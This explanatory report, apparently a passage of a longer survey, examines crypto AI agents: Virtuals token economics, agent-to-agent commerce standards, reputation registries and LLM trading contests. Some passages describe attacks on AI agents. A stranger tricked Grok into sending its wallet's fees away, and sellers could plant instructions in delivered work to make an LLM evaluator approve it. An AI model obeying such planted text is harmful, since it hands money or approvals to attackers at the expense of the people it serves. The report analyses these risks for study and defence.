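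Even those votes were insecure in the version that Code4rena reviewed. Anyone could stake the smallest possible amount on behalf of a large voter and name themselves as that voter's delegate. An attacker could repeat this with several large voters to gather a majority and pass a proposal. Virtuals also marked this finding as "informative".

A project can still promise more than the standard contracts provide. AIXBT gave people who held more than 600,000 of its tokens access to a terminal with trading information. Coin Bureau advises buyers to check each project's contracts and legal agreements, because a token does not by itself give its holder shares in a company, ownership of the software or a claim on income.

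### One currency for every agent

People buy agent tokens with VIRTUAL, both on the curve and in the Uniswap pool that follows it, so a token's dollar price is its price in VIRTUAL multiplied by the dollar price of VIRTUAL. Jessica (2026) reports that the platform's whitepaper calls VIRTUAL the "monetary backbone" of the system.

Suppose two unrelated agents' tokens each cost 0.01 VIRTUAL and VIRTUAL costs $2, so each token is worth two cents. If VIRTUAL falls to $1, both tokens drop to one cent, even if nobody sells either token and both agents are working as before.

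Demand for one agent token can also raise the prices of the others. A person who wants an agent token and has only dollars must first buy VIRTUAL, or use a service that does so for them. The purchase tends to raise the price of VIRTUAL and, with it, the dollar price of every other agent token on the platform. When holders cash out, they sell VIRTUAL, which tends to lower those prices. One agent's success could therefore make the whole group look successful, and a rush to sell one token could hurt holders of the others even if nothing had gone wrong with their agents.

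Traders can weaken this link. Someone who believes that a token is worth two cents regardless of what happens to VIRTUAL can buy it at one cent and push its price back up. But they need a reason to believe it is worth two cents, and such a reason is hard to find when the agent has no income and its token gives holders no claim on any.

The arrangement benefited holders of VIRTUAL, including the platform, whose treasury received 35 percent of the fixed supply of 1 billion. Eren, repeating the company's figures, wrote that in the launchpad's first three weeks, agent-token trades through VIRTUAL totaled $250 million and the pools took in 15 million VIRTUAL. The arrangement also makes investors' results hard to measure. Yu and colleagues left Virtuals agents out of their calculation of holders' profits because they could not tell which agent a person had bought VIRTUAL for.

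### Thousands of launches

Creators launched about 1,000 agents in those three weeks. By the time of tpan's newsletter, the total had passed 9,000, and creators had spent more than 7 million VIRTUAL on launches. At 100 VIRTUAL each, launch fees would account for only about 900,000 VIRTUAL, so most of the rest was presumably creators buying their own tokens. Yu and colleagues put the number of agents at over 17,000 by September 2025. Virtuals announced a total of more than 18,000 in February 2026, according to Coin Bureau.

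These are totals of launches, so they include agents that never graduated and projects that their creators abandoned, and would include a token like Cat. They also show how quickly interest faded. By these rounded numbers, about as many agents launched in the five months to February 2026 as in the first three weeks.

### Genesis, Unicorn and the platform in 2026

Bonding curves had not stopped snipers, because the first buyers still got the lowest price. Virtuals introduced a launch method called Genesis in April 2025, according to Reletter's listing of the company's newsletter. Users earned points for taking part in the platform and pledged them, along with VIRTUAL, for a share of a new token. Bankless reported that 37.5 percent of each token's supply went to these users. By early May more than 8,300 addresses had used Genesis, according to DWF Labs, a crypto trading and investment firm.

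Genesis removed the advantage of speed, but it gave speculators a reason to collect points. Bankless described a "frenzy" for points after early Genesis tokens multiplied in price. One, BasisOS, rose seventeenfold in a week to a market capitalisation of about $17 million. Someone with enough points could still get tokens early and sell them to people who came later, as A did to B.

Virtuals replaced Genesis with a third method, Unicorn, in the autumn of 2025. Miller (2025), in *Unicorn Launches New Tokenization Framework for AI Agents*, reported that projects could now launch when they were ready instead of on a fixed schedule, and that founders' funding depended on reaching certain valuations. Those valuations reflect what buyers will pay for the token, which may have little to do with how well the agent works. A separate route for established teams, Titan, does not use the curve. MEXC,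 a crypto exchange, says Titan requires a valuation of at least $50 million and a pool with $500,000 worth of VIRTUAL.

By October 2026, Virtuals offered several ways to launch a token. Coin Bureau, which earns commissions on some of its links, describes a standard route that still uses a bonding curve, the 42,000 VIRTUAL threshold and the ten-year lock. Creators can now add a tax against snipers that starts at 99 percent of a purchase and falls to one percent over up to 98 minutes. Another option, called 60 Days, gives buyers a conditional refund if the founder decides not to continue. A newer route, Occupy, prices agent tokens against blockchain versions of company shares, so these tokens do not depend on VIRTUAL the way earlier ones did.

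Developers can now also use Virtuals' wallets, payment tools and computing services, and its Agent Commerce Protocol for jobs between agents, without issuing a token for their agent. Tiger Research writes that Virtuals once relied on fees from issuing and trading agent tokens and has since extended its funding business to robotics companies.

Trading on the curve has become small. It totaled $256,616 in the week before 7 October 2026, excluding tokens that had already moved to public exchanges. Over the preceding 30 days, Virtuals' products generated $529,198 in fees, of which the platform's treasury kept $159,883. DefiLlama, the crypto-tracking site from which Coin Bureau took these figures, recorded no revenue for token holders over the same period.

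## Did agents do business with one another?

Virtuals launched its Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) in February 2025, after most agent tokens had lost nearly 90 percent of their peak price. *Virtuals Protocol ACP* (Eren, 2025) reports that the company had concluded that general-purpose agents did nothing well. Under ACP, each agent would specialise and pay other agents for whatever else it needed. Forkast notes that OpenAI and Stripe have an unrelated protocol with the same initials.

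### One job, from request to payment

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, turned the arrangement into a draft standard for smart contracts. Suppose that a marketing agent wants an illustration and is willing to pay $10 for it. Under the draft, together with the registry that Eren describes, the job would go like this:

1. **Request.** The buyer finds an illustrator in ACP's registry, which lists each agent's abilities and prices. The buyer's software creates a job on the blockchain with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator, who will judge the work.
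2. **Negotiation.** The two agents settle the task and the price. Delphi Digital adds that ACP stores a "Proof of Agreement" on the blockchain.
3. **Payment into escrow.** The contract takes $10 from the buyer and holds it. The buyer's software has to repeat the agreed price in this step, so the payment fails if the seller has changed the price in the meantime.
4. **Delivery.** The seller hands over the illustration and records a reference to it in the contract. The reference can be a hash, a short string computed from the file that would change if the file did.
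5. **Evaluation.** The evaluator approves or rejects the work. The contract then pays the seller, minus any platform fee, or refunds the buyer. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

Escrow helps strangers trade when payments are hard to reverse. The seller can confirm that the money exists before starting work. Escrow also keeps the buyer from simply taking the money back after receiving the work, and the seller from taking it without delivering.

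### What escrow cannot settle

The contract cannot assess the illustration and checks only that the approval came from the evaluator's address. The draft allows the buyer to be the evaluator, so a buyer could reject the illustration, get the $10 back and still keep the work. Naming a different address as evaluator doesn't guarantee independence, since one person can own many addresses. The seller also goes unpaid if an honest evaluator is offline until the deadline.

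Eren reports that ACP evaluators earn a percentage of the transaction. If they receive it only when a job succeeds, they have a reason to approve bad work.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested the ERC-8183 escrow on a private blockchain by staging a range of failures. The seller's task was to compute the hash of a document, so each job had one right answer. When the evaluator was just an address with the power to approve, the contract paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. Replacing the evaluator's judgement with a program that checked the answer stopped all payments for wrong submissions, but half the correct ones still went unpaid. The contract paid for all 16 once the seller could run the check itself. Because the researchers chose the failures, the results show what the contract permits but not how often evaluators fail.

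No program can check an illustration this way, so the evaluator would probably be a language model. Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge answers to 120 requests that people had already rated for helpfulness. By the researchers' cutoff, 48 answers were good enough and 72 were not. A small model, Qwen3.5 2B, approved 57 of the 72 poor answers. The larger Qwen3.5 9B approved only 19 of them but also failed to approve 19 of the 48 good ones. The researchers then fed the models' decisions into the escrow contract, which carried out every one correctly.

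### Luna's purchases

The best-known deal between two agents came before ACP. According to BitDegree's *AI Agents Go Solo*, the Virtuals agent Luna posted on X on 19 December 2024 that it needed an image. Another agent, Stix, offered to make one, and Luna paid it $1. AMBCrypto gives the payment as 0.261 VIRTUAL, which would be worth $1 only if VIRTUAL traded at about $3.83.

BitDegree called this the first crypto transaction between AI agents without human input. *The first-ever AI-to-AI crypto transaction has just happened* (Eliaçık, 2024) had already announced a first transaction between AI agents in September, more than three months earlier.

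The Virtuals team had created Luna, and people had to give it a goal, an X account and a way to pay. Software like GAME could then have chosen each step, from posting the request to sending the dollar, so the story is plausible. The payment record alone can't confirm it, as with elizaOS agents. Logs from both agents' software would be much better evidence.

A person clearly prompted another of Luna's purchases. After exchanging posts with Jesse Pollak, a developer of the Base blockchain, Luna asked an agent called Byte to send him a pizza. Byte placed the $30 order through Coinbase Commerce, a crypto payment service. CryptoRank described Byte as the only agent that filled orders from other agents, so Luna had few suppliers to choose from. Both purchases were demonstrations, and they attracted publicity worth far more than the $31 they cost.

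### Grok, Bankr and the DRB token

The token DRB came from an exchange between Grok and Bankr, two systems built by different companies. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who tag it on X. Bankr, a bot, trades and creates tokens in response to posts. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* explains that Bankr links each X account that interacts with it to a new wallet, which the account's owner can manage.

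On 7 March 2025, a user called domin asked Grok to suggest a name and ticker for a token that Bankr could create. Grok's reply began "For BankrBot deployment" and proposed the name DebtReliefBot and the ticker DRB. Bankr then created the token through Clanker, a token-launching service on Base.

Accounts differ on who created the token. Peaster (2025) writes in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that the user, domin, deployed it. A description on the marketplace OpenSea calls it the first "agent-to-agent" token and doesn't mention domin. Clanker pays a share of trading fees to a token's creator, and Bankr's founder said that these fees went to Grok's wallet, so Bankr's software seems to have treated Grok as the creator. But domin had the idea of making a token and chose the bot that would make it, while Grok supplied the name and Bankr carried out the order.

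Traders then drove up the value of DRB. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) put DRB's market capitalisation at more than $30 million, while Coinlive reported a peak above $40 million and a later fall to about $18 million. Estimates of the fees Grok had earned ranged from about $183,000 (BlockTempo) to $270,000 (ForkLog). Some of the fees were in DRB and similar tokens, so the estimates depended on token prices at the time.

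Grok soon lost money. In a post from the same day, quoted by BlockTempo, Bankr's founder, who uses the name Deployer, said anyone could make Clanker pay out the fees into Grok's Bankr wallet. Deployer said someone did this and then tricked Grok into sending the money away.

xAI did not have to give Grok a payment tool for this to work. Grok could post on X, and Bankr acted on its posts. Bankr's reliance on X logins makes sense for human users, because strangers normally can't post from someone else's account. With a chatbot that answers the public, a stranger can often get the account to post a particular sentence just by asking.

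Deployer's explanation, quoted by Coinlive, was that Grok "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet or safeguard its funds." By 13 March, Bankr had stopped responding to Grok. The two had created 17 tokens by then, according to The Block.

### Who registered as an agent in 2026

A newer standard, ERC-8004, gives researchers far more agents to count. It began operating on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and is meant to help agents decide which strangers to deal with. One contract gives each agent an NFT as its identity, and the NFT can link to a file describing the agent's services. A second records ratings from customers. Developers have planned a third for independent checks of agents' work.

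Anyone can register an identity, whether or not they have an agent. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 identities, all registered in under eight hours. Only 394 wallets owned them, and the ten largest owners held 51 percent. Only 72 of the identities had a description that Liu could retrieve and read. One address submitted 645 of the 980 ratings in the dataset.

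The first day of a new registry might be unusual. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, followed three blockchains until 13 May 2026 and counted 173,473 registrations:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
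| Share of ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

By these percentages, roughly 12,000 identities, or seven percent, had a valid file that declared a service. The number of working agents was probably lower, because a file can declare a service that doesn't work. On BNB Smart Chain, 91 percent of the agents with usable descriptions claimed to trade or provide other financial services, but most of those descriptions came from two templates.

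To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the address that first sent each reviewer money. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, because unrelated customers of one exchange can receive their first funds from the same address. But the largest groups of reviewers also moved through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which makes coordination more likely.

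Faking a good reputation costs very little. If an agent has four ratings that average 80 out of 100, its owner can raise the average to 90 by adding four ratings of 100 from new addresses. The median cost of a rating on Base was $0.0027, so this would cost about one cent. The contract doesn't limit ratings to 100, so a single rating of 130 would have the same effect. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and expects other services to filter the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems it relies on did not yet exist.

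Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 blockchains on 3 August. Their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than Xiong and colleagues' totals from almost three months earlier. Registrations accumulate, so the two groups must have counted differently. Small differences between such totals therefore mean little.

### Counting payments and finding trade

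Registrations cost almost nothing, so payments should be better evidence of business. Many agents pay by x402, a method that Coinbase's developer division published in 2025. When a program requests something from a server, such as market data, the server returns a price and the code 402, the web's standard code for "Payment Required". The program signs an authorisation to pay in a stablecoin, usually USDC, and a service called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain.

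Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five and a half cents each. The payments came from 16,892 addresses and went to 84,314. The average buyer made 689 payments totaling about $38, and the average seller received about $7.60.

The x402 protocol is meant for tiny payments, since a card network's fixed fee would take all the revenue from a five-cent sale. But the payment figures don't show how many agents were trading, because an ordinary script can pay by x402 without a language model, and one person can own both the buying and the selling address. The payment record also doesn't show what the buyer received.

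Xiong and colleagues looked at registered agents on Base whose x402 income they could identify. The median agent had received 70 cents and the average was $16.74, so a few agents must have earned much more than the rest.

Sun and colleagues tried to connect the 980 ratings of the first 10,000 Ethereum agents to actual sales. They could read the documents attached to 219 of the ratings. Two led to confirmed payments from the reviewer to the agent, but neither identified the work the agent had delivered. Good evidence of useful trade would connect a payment to a specific task, its result and a buyer with no ties to the seller. None of the documents did all of this.

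Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offered tools to other programs, and 445 of them had sent at least one transaction in 2026. About 15 percent of these transactions were trades on decentralised exchanges, and more than half could not be classified. If an agent had no wallet of its own, the researchers used its owner's address, so a person may have made some of the trades.

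Subsidies make sales figures harder to interpret. Virtuals announced in a press release on SalesTechStar, *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*, that it would distribute up to $1 million a month to agents that sold services through ACP. If the payout for a sale exceeded the fees, an operator could profit by having one of its agents buy from another. This is a prediction based on the incentive, not a report of fraud.

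### Risks that arise between agents

In Grok's loss, one agent's output became another's instruction. ACP creates many more opportunities for this, because the buyer, the seller and the evaluator all read text that someone else wrote. A seller could hide an instruction to approve the work in the work it delivers. This is still a prediction for ACP jobs, but Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted instructions changed how a shopping agent ranked products. Later experiments tested such attacks more directly on agents with wallets.

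A seller can also influence a buyer without giving it any instructions. Experiments cited by Sun and colleagues found that an opening price or the wording of a listing could change what agents bought or paid. Sun and colleagues use an auction model to show one possible consequence. Suppose two agents bid for an item worth $10 to one and $8 to the other, and the winner pays the loser's bid. Normally, the first agent wins and pays $8. If a persuasive description makes both bid $3 too much, the first still wins but pays $11, more than the item is worth to it. The model assumes this effect on bids, and nobody has measured such losses in a live agent market.

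Payments can go wrong even when both agents are honest. Sun and colleagues tested x402 by interrupting payments. With the default settings, the server completed the work without being paid. When the server charged first, the buyer sometimes paid and got nothing. Jin and colleagues found similar problems outside the laboratory, in developers' bug reports, including a case in which a server rejected a valid payment.

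Hiring more evaluators may not help if they make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues paired Qwen3.5 9B with Google's Gemma 4 E4B and required both to approve an answer. This reduced the number of poor answers approved from 19 to 17, and only because Gemma failed to give a usable verdict on the other two. Gemma may simply have been lenient, so the test does not prove that the models shared a particular weakness. The researchers also give a formula for the value of *n* evaluators whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*:

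*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n*ₑ is the number of independent evaluators that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.5, seven evaluators are as informative as 1.75 independent ones, and adding more evaluators can't raise *n*ₑ above two.

Eren describes an "autonomous hedge fund" that Virtuals helped assemble, in which an agent called Axelrod invests customers' money using tips from AIXBT and other agents. If many funds bought the same tips, one bad tip could lead them all to buy the same token.

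Ten agents might then each spend $10,000 on the token. In the pool from the first section, with 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000, the first agent would pay an average of 11 cents per token and the tenth would pay 38 cents. Whoever writes the tip can arrange to be the first buyer, then sell those tokens for about $30,800 at the expense of those that bought later.

This kind of crowding by agents is so far only a prediction. To observe it, researchers would need to find wallets with different owners buying the same token just after the same tip, and show that software made the decisions. Agent tokens peaked at around the same time during the boom, but people following one another could have caused that.

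## Did the agents trade on their own, and did they trade well?

Most of the agents that promised to invest probably didn't place their own trades, but nobody has a reliable count. Yu and colleagues made the most systematic attempt at one, starting with about 1,900 crypto projects that the price-tracking site CoinGecko had tagged as AI and that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025. They added 182 venture-funded projects from a fundraising database, 52 of which were already on the first list.

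Most of these projects sold infrastructure, such as computing power or data. To find the investment agents, the researchers kept only projects that worked with open blockchain services such as decentralised exchanges, had investing or investment advice as their main purpose, and presented themselves as using AI. That left 1,035 projects, some of which may not actually use AI, since the researchers relied on the projects' own publicity for the last condition. They then excluded bots that people run on their own computers and picked ten projects to study closely.

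Three of the ten actively traded pooled funds: ai16z's agent, Axelrod and Alpha Arena. Alpha Arena was a trading contest funded by its organiser, so only the other two traded with money raised by selling a token to the public.

The researchers did not choose the ten at random and don't claim they represent the market. Even if the sample had been random, three traders out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 65 percent.

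Interviews with developers are better evidence that trading agents were rare. Yu and colleagues spoke to core contributors to elizaOS and Virtuals. The elizaOS team had wanted agents to trade on a combination of social media sentiment, blockchain data and private information, mainly in small memecoins, where early information can be valuable. The team had since concluded that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialised data.

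The Virtuals team said most agents on its platform were basic API integrations, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level." An API lets one program request data or a service from another. A basic integration might fetch prices, pass them to a language model and post the model's comments on X.

These admissions are more believable because both companies had reasons to make their agents sound capable. But the researchers spoke to only a few people, who gave no figures. The Virtuals team also attributed success to founders with trading experience, which puts the blame for failed agents on their founders rather than on the platform.

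### Why a public wallet doesn't settle the question

Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not confirm for any of the four that software had placed the trades without a person's approval.

As with the elizaOS agents, a valid signature proves only that someone or something used the private key. The blockchain records a purchase by an agent's wallet the same way whether a language model picked the token, a simple script reacted to a fall in its price, or the operator bought it by hand.

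Trading patterns over time are limited evidence of whether an agent traded on its own. A wallet that trades every five minutes, day and night, for three weeks almost certainly runs on software, but that software may not include a language model. If an agent trades only twice a week, its pattern looks the same as that of a person who trades that often.

An operator can also control an agent without touching its wallet. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes how the host, meaning whoever controls the machine, can replace the advertised model, alter the prices or messages the model receives, or make up its replies. Hosts can also run the model many times and release only the replies they like, much as Truth Terminal's creator openly did. According to the paper, some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

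They also compared the platforms. GAME, the agent software from Virtuals, leaves the operator in control. They rated elizaOS as partly independent of the host because developers can add experimental tools for proving what an agent did, but its standard setup still requires people to trust the operator.

### What technical proofs could establish

A trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor, could fill much of this gap. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can certify that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Suppose a program generates an agent's private key inside this environment and has no way to export the key or accept manual orders. Every payment from the agent's wallet must then have come from the program, as long as the hardware is secure.

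Somebody still has to read the program to find out whether it accepts manual orders. The operator could also put "buy this token now" in the model's prompt, in which case the certificate would be genuine but a person would have made the decision.

The certificate also cannot guarantee that the program's information is true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that gets a report of rain from a weather website. Trusted hardware can prove that the report came from that website, but not that it was raining. A trading agent has the same problem when a price service gives it a wrong price.

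Many agents also use a model that runs on another company's servers, where the operator's protected processor can't observe it. Grigor and colleagues designed a system called VET for such agents. The developer publishes an identity document that lists the agent's model, its tools and the accepted methods of proof. Each output then comes with a signed execution trace, a verifiable record of the requests and replies that produced it.

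Grigor and colleagues recommend authenticating the model's replies with Web Proofs, which are notarised transcripts of the encrypted connection between the agent and the model's provider. A transcript prevents the operator from inventing a reply. The overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct request, which would probably be acceptable for an agent that trades every few minutes. The researchers also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that produces a proof for every decision.

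These traces authenticate the decisions an operator releases without revealing any it withholds. An operator could ask the agent five times at noon whether to buy a token, get four refusals and one approval, and publish only the approval, with a valid proof. It could also delay a decision until the price had changed. Grigor and colleagues therefore treat proof of an agent's full independence from its host as an unsolved problem. VET also relies on the model's provider to run the model it advertises.

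### Alpha Arena

An agent can trade entirely by itself and still lose money. In a contest called Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave six well-known models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange. The contest began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders can go long to gain when the price rises or short to gain when it falls. Leverage lets them hold a position larger than their deposit. With tenfold leverage, a 5 percent price move against the trader costs half the deposit. At a little under 10 percent, the exchange closes the position to protect itself, which is called liquidation.

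Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Every two or three minutes, software sent each model prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies, along with the model's own balance and open positions. All six models got the same instructions. A model could open a long or short position, hold it or close it. To open one, it had to choose the size and leverage, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and set a profit target and a stop loss, the price at which it would close the position to limit losses. It received no news and no history of its earlier decisions, apart from the plans attached to its open positions.

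Nof1 published one trade in detail. On 19 October, when its account was worth about $10,259, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 per bitcoin, a position of about $67,000. Claude set a profit target of $111,000, and over almost 16 hours it chose to keep the position 443 times in a row. The position closed automatically when bitcoin reached the target. Bitcoin's price had risen less than 3 percent, but Claude made about $1,840 before fees, or 18 percent of its account. Two weeks later, it had lost that gain and more than 40 percent of its starting money.

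ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

Together, the six models lost about 30 percent of their money. Other reports give a larger loss for GPT-5. Jiemian puts it at more than 62 percent, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts it at 63 percent.

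### Why one short contest says little

Qwen's first place could easily have been luck. Suppose a trader has no skill and chance moves their account up or down by about 8 percent on a typical day. Claude's bitcoin position would have moved its account that much whenever bitcoin moved by 1.2 percent. Good and bad days partly cancel out, so the typical movement grows with the square root of the number of days. Over 17 days, the typical movement would be 8 × √17, or about 33 percent. Ignoring fees, the trader would finish at least 22 percent ahead about a quarter of the time. Among six such traders acting independently, the chance that at least one did this well would be about 82 percent.

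Qwen also tended to take the largest positions in Nof1's trial runs. Large positions make both very high and very low finishes more likely, regardless of the trader's skill.

Small, arbitrary differences in timing also affect results. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) compared identical setups that ran on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one setup lost $88 and the other gained $21.

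The instructions also affected how the models traded. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt stated the order, so they could mistake a falling price for a rising one. Nof1 fixed this by reversing the list. In early trials the models also traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades, sized according to the model's confidence. But confidence seemed unrelated to performance. Qwen regularly reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, whatever their results.

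A different prompt might have produced a different winner. Nof1 acknowledged this, as well as the short period and small sample, and said the rankings had changed between runs. The contest is better evidence of the models' habits, which stayed fairly consistent. For example, Claude rarely went short, and Gemini made the most trades.

Nof1 held another round in late 2025, this time with US technology stocks. Eight models competed in four two-week contests, with $10,000 per model per contest. Together they lost about a third of the money and made a profit in only six of 32 results, according to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). ForkLog reports that the leading model gained 12 percent and made money in all four contests. Bloomberg identifies the best performer as Grok 4.20. If the two reports used the same final results, the other seven models made a profit only twice in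 28 attempts.

In one contest, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. This is consistent with frequent trading having hurt the models, but two examples can't establish that.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading contests, including Alpha Arena. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. When a contest has many entrants, one will often profit by chance, so the median is more informative.

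### Three benchmarks from 2025

A profit alone doesn't show skill if the whole market was rising, so researchers often compare an agent's return with the return from buying the same assets at the start and holding them. If holding earns 10 percent and the agent earns 6, the agent's trading has left its owner four percentage points worse off.

Yu and colleagues summarise three benchmarks from 2025:

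- **StockBench**, by Chen and colleagues, had language-model agents trade stocks from the Dow Jones Industrial Average over four months. Most did worse than buy-and-hold.
- **AI-Trader**, by Fan and colleagues, tested agents in real time on US stocks, mainland Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. The researchers concluded that a model's general intelligence did not carry over into trading ability.
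- **When Agents Trade**, by Qian and colleagues, compared agents in several live markets. The design of the system around the model, including its memory and tools, affected profits more than the choice of model.

The last result gave developers some reason for optimism, because they can improve the surrounding system without waiting for a better model. Luo and colleagues found that a team of agents managing a portfolio of the 30 largest cryptocurrencies outperformed single agents. But this is a lower standard than beating buy-and-hold, since the single agents may have traded badly.

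The models in these benchmarks are now old, and the scores are best read as a record of what models could do in 2025.

### How a backtest can mislead

Traders usually test a strategy by running it on past prices, which is called a backtest and is much faster than waiting for new prices. A backtest works reasonably well for a fixed rule such as "buy after a 5 percent fall", as long as the developer didn't design the rule with those same prices in mind.

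When a language model is tested on past markets, its training data may include accounts of what happened next, a problem called lookahead bias. For example, a model asked in 2026 to trade as if it were March 2020 can buy near the bottom of that month's stock market crash because its training data describes the recovery that followed. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the information can affect its choices without appearing in its explanation.

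Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University tried to remove this advantage by hiding the identities of Chinese stocks. According to *AI cannot pick stocks*, a newsletter post about their work, five of ten models still beat the main Chinese index. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3 percent and the index gained 36.9 percent, while a Kimi model lost 24.2 percent.

The researchers then asked how much of each return came from choosing good stocks. A portfolio can beat an index just by holding a type of stock that does well, such as shares in small companies. After they subtracted these effects, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive result, a gain of 0.2 percent. The other nine, even Qwen, had chosen stocks that did worse than expected for their type.

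Trying many strategies on the same data can also make useless ones look good. If a developer tests 35 useless strategies and accepts any with less than a 5 percent chance of doing so well by luck, one or two will usually pass. Barton and colleagues had similar trouble and retracted three of their own apparent successes, one of which came from an error in the timestamps.

### Two fleets of agents in 2026

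DX Research Group, the company where Barton and colleagues work, ran the largest recent test. In February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded real money for 21 days. Users deposited ether in accounts called vaults, and each agent traded 12 memecoins on the Base blockchain. About every five minutes, software asked the language model Qwen3 whether to buy, sell or wait. The agents carried out about 300,000 blockchain actions.

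This is a much clearer case of autonomous execution than most agents from the 2024 boom, although the evidence comes from the operator's own logs. Users wrote a strategy and set five sliders that controlled things like how often the agent traded and how much risk it took, but they did not approve each trade.

Only 16.2 percent of the vaults finished with a profit, and the median vault kept roughly half its money (a return of 0.492). Yet users as a group withdrew 92 percent of the ether they had deposited. Barton and colleagues don't reconcile these figures. Both could be right if the largest vaults lost less, because the median gives every vault equal weight.

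The agents paid an unusually high fee of 2.3 percent on each swap, so an agent that bought and sold with all its money ten times would lose 37 percent to fees even if prices never changed. The contest also periodically eliminated the weakest token. The losses are therefore a poor measure of the model's judgement by itself.

The agents also crowded into the same trade. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought a token called FEET within one hour. The previous section described how a shared tip might cause such a rush, but these agents may not have needed one, because they all used the same model and chose from the same 12 tokens.

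The company's second fleet began trading perpetual futures on Hyperliquid in June 2026. Users created more than 500 agents, with around 100 active at a time. Most traded with simulated money at live prices, and nearly all used a newer model, Qwen 3.7 Plus. By late July the fleet had lost $217,000 in closed trades. It would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so fees weren't the main cause.

Barton and colleagues compared the fleet with 1,961 human traders on Hyperliquid over a few days in August:

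| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Median time holding a position | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The comparison is imperfect because the humans came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders, and the sample included only 353 completed trades by agents. The simulation, however, gave the agents some help by ignoring slippage and the regular funding payments between traders, and by liquidating losing positions later than the real exchange would.

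The agents also generally failed to reduce their leverage when prices were moving sharply, which a careful trader normally does. The researchers divided 6,400 trades into six groups by how much the price had been moving beforehand, and the median leverage was five in every group. In the calmest group, a typical hourly price movement of 0.3 percent would change the value of the deposit by about 1.5 percent. In the wildest group, a typical movement of 1.75 percent would change it by almost 9 percent. The median loss per trade rose from 0.1 percent in the calmest group to nearly 1 percent in the wildest.

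If the software had automatically closed each position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain, the average result would have improved by 0.39 percentage points per trade. But none of the 16 exit rules tested would have made the fleet profitable.

### How much the model decided

The second fleet also shows that an agent can place all its own trades while people make many of the important decisions. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4 on average. Users who named a leverage level in their written strategy usually got close to it.

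The way the software displayed coins also affected what agents bought. It listed the three coins whose prices had risen most, and agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was otherwise similar but not listed. A developer's choice to list three coins instead of four influenced thousands of dollars' worth of trades.

If people and software determine so much, a better model may not help much. Barton and colleagues tested this by replaying 416 situations from the fleet's records with three models, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7. They compared each choice with the best one available in hindsight. All three models fell short by between 2.63 and 2.64 percentage points. When the models could not stay out of the market, their picks ranked about where random picks would.

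Claude changed its choice in 35 percent of cases when asked again, compared with 90 to 95 percent for the Qwen models. Running Claude through the test cost $203.61, compared with $8.25 for Qwen 3.7 Plus. The test covered only seven days and three models, so it could have missed a small advantage, and other models might do better.

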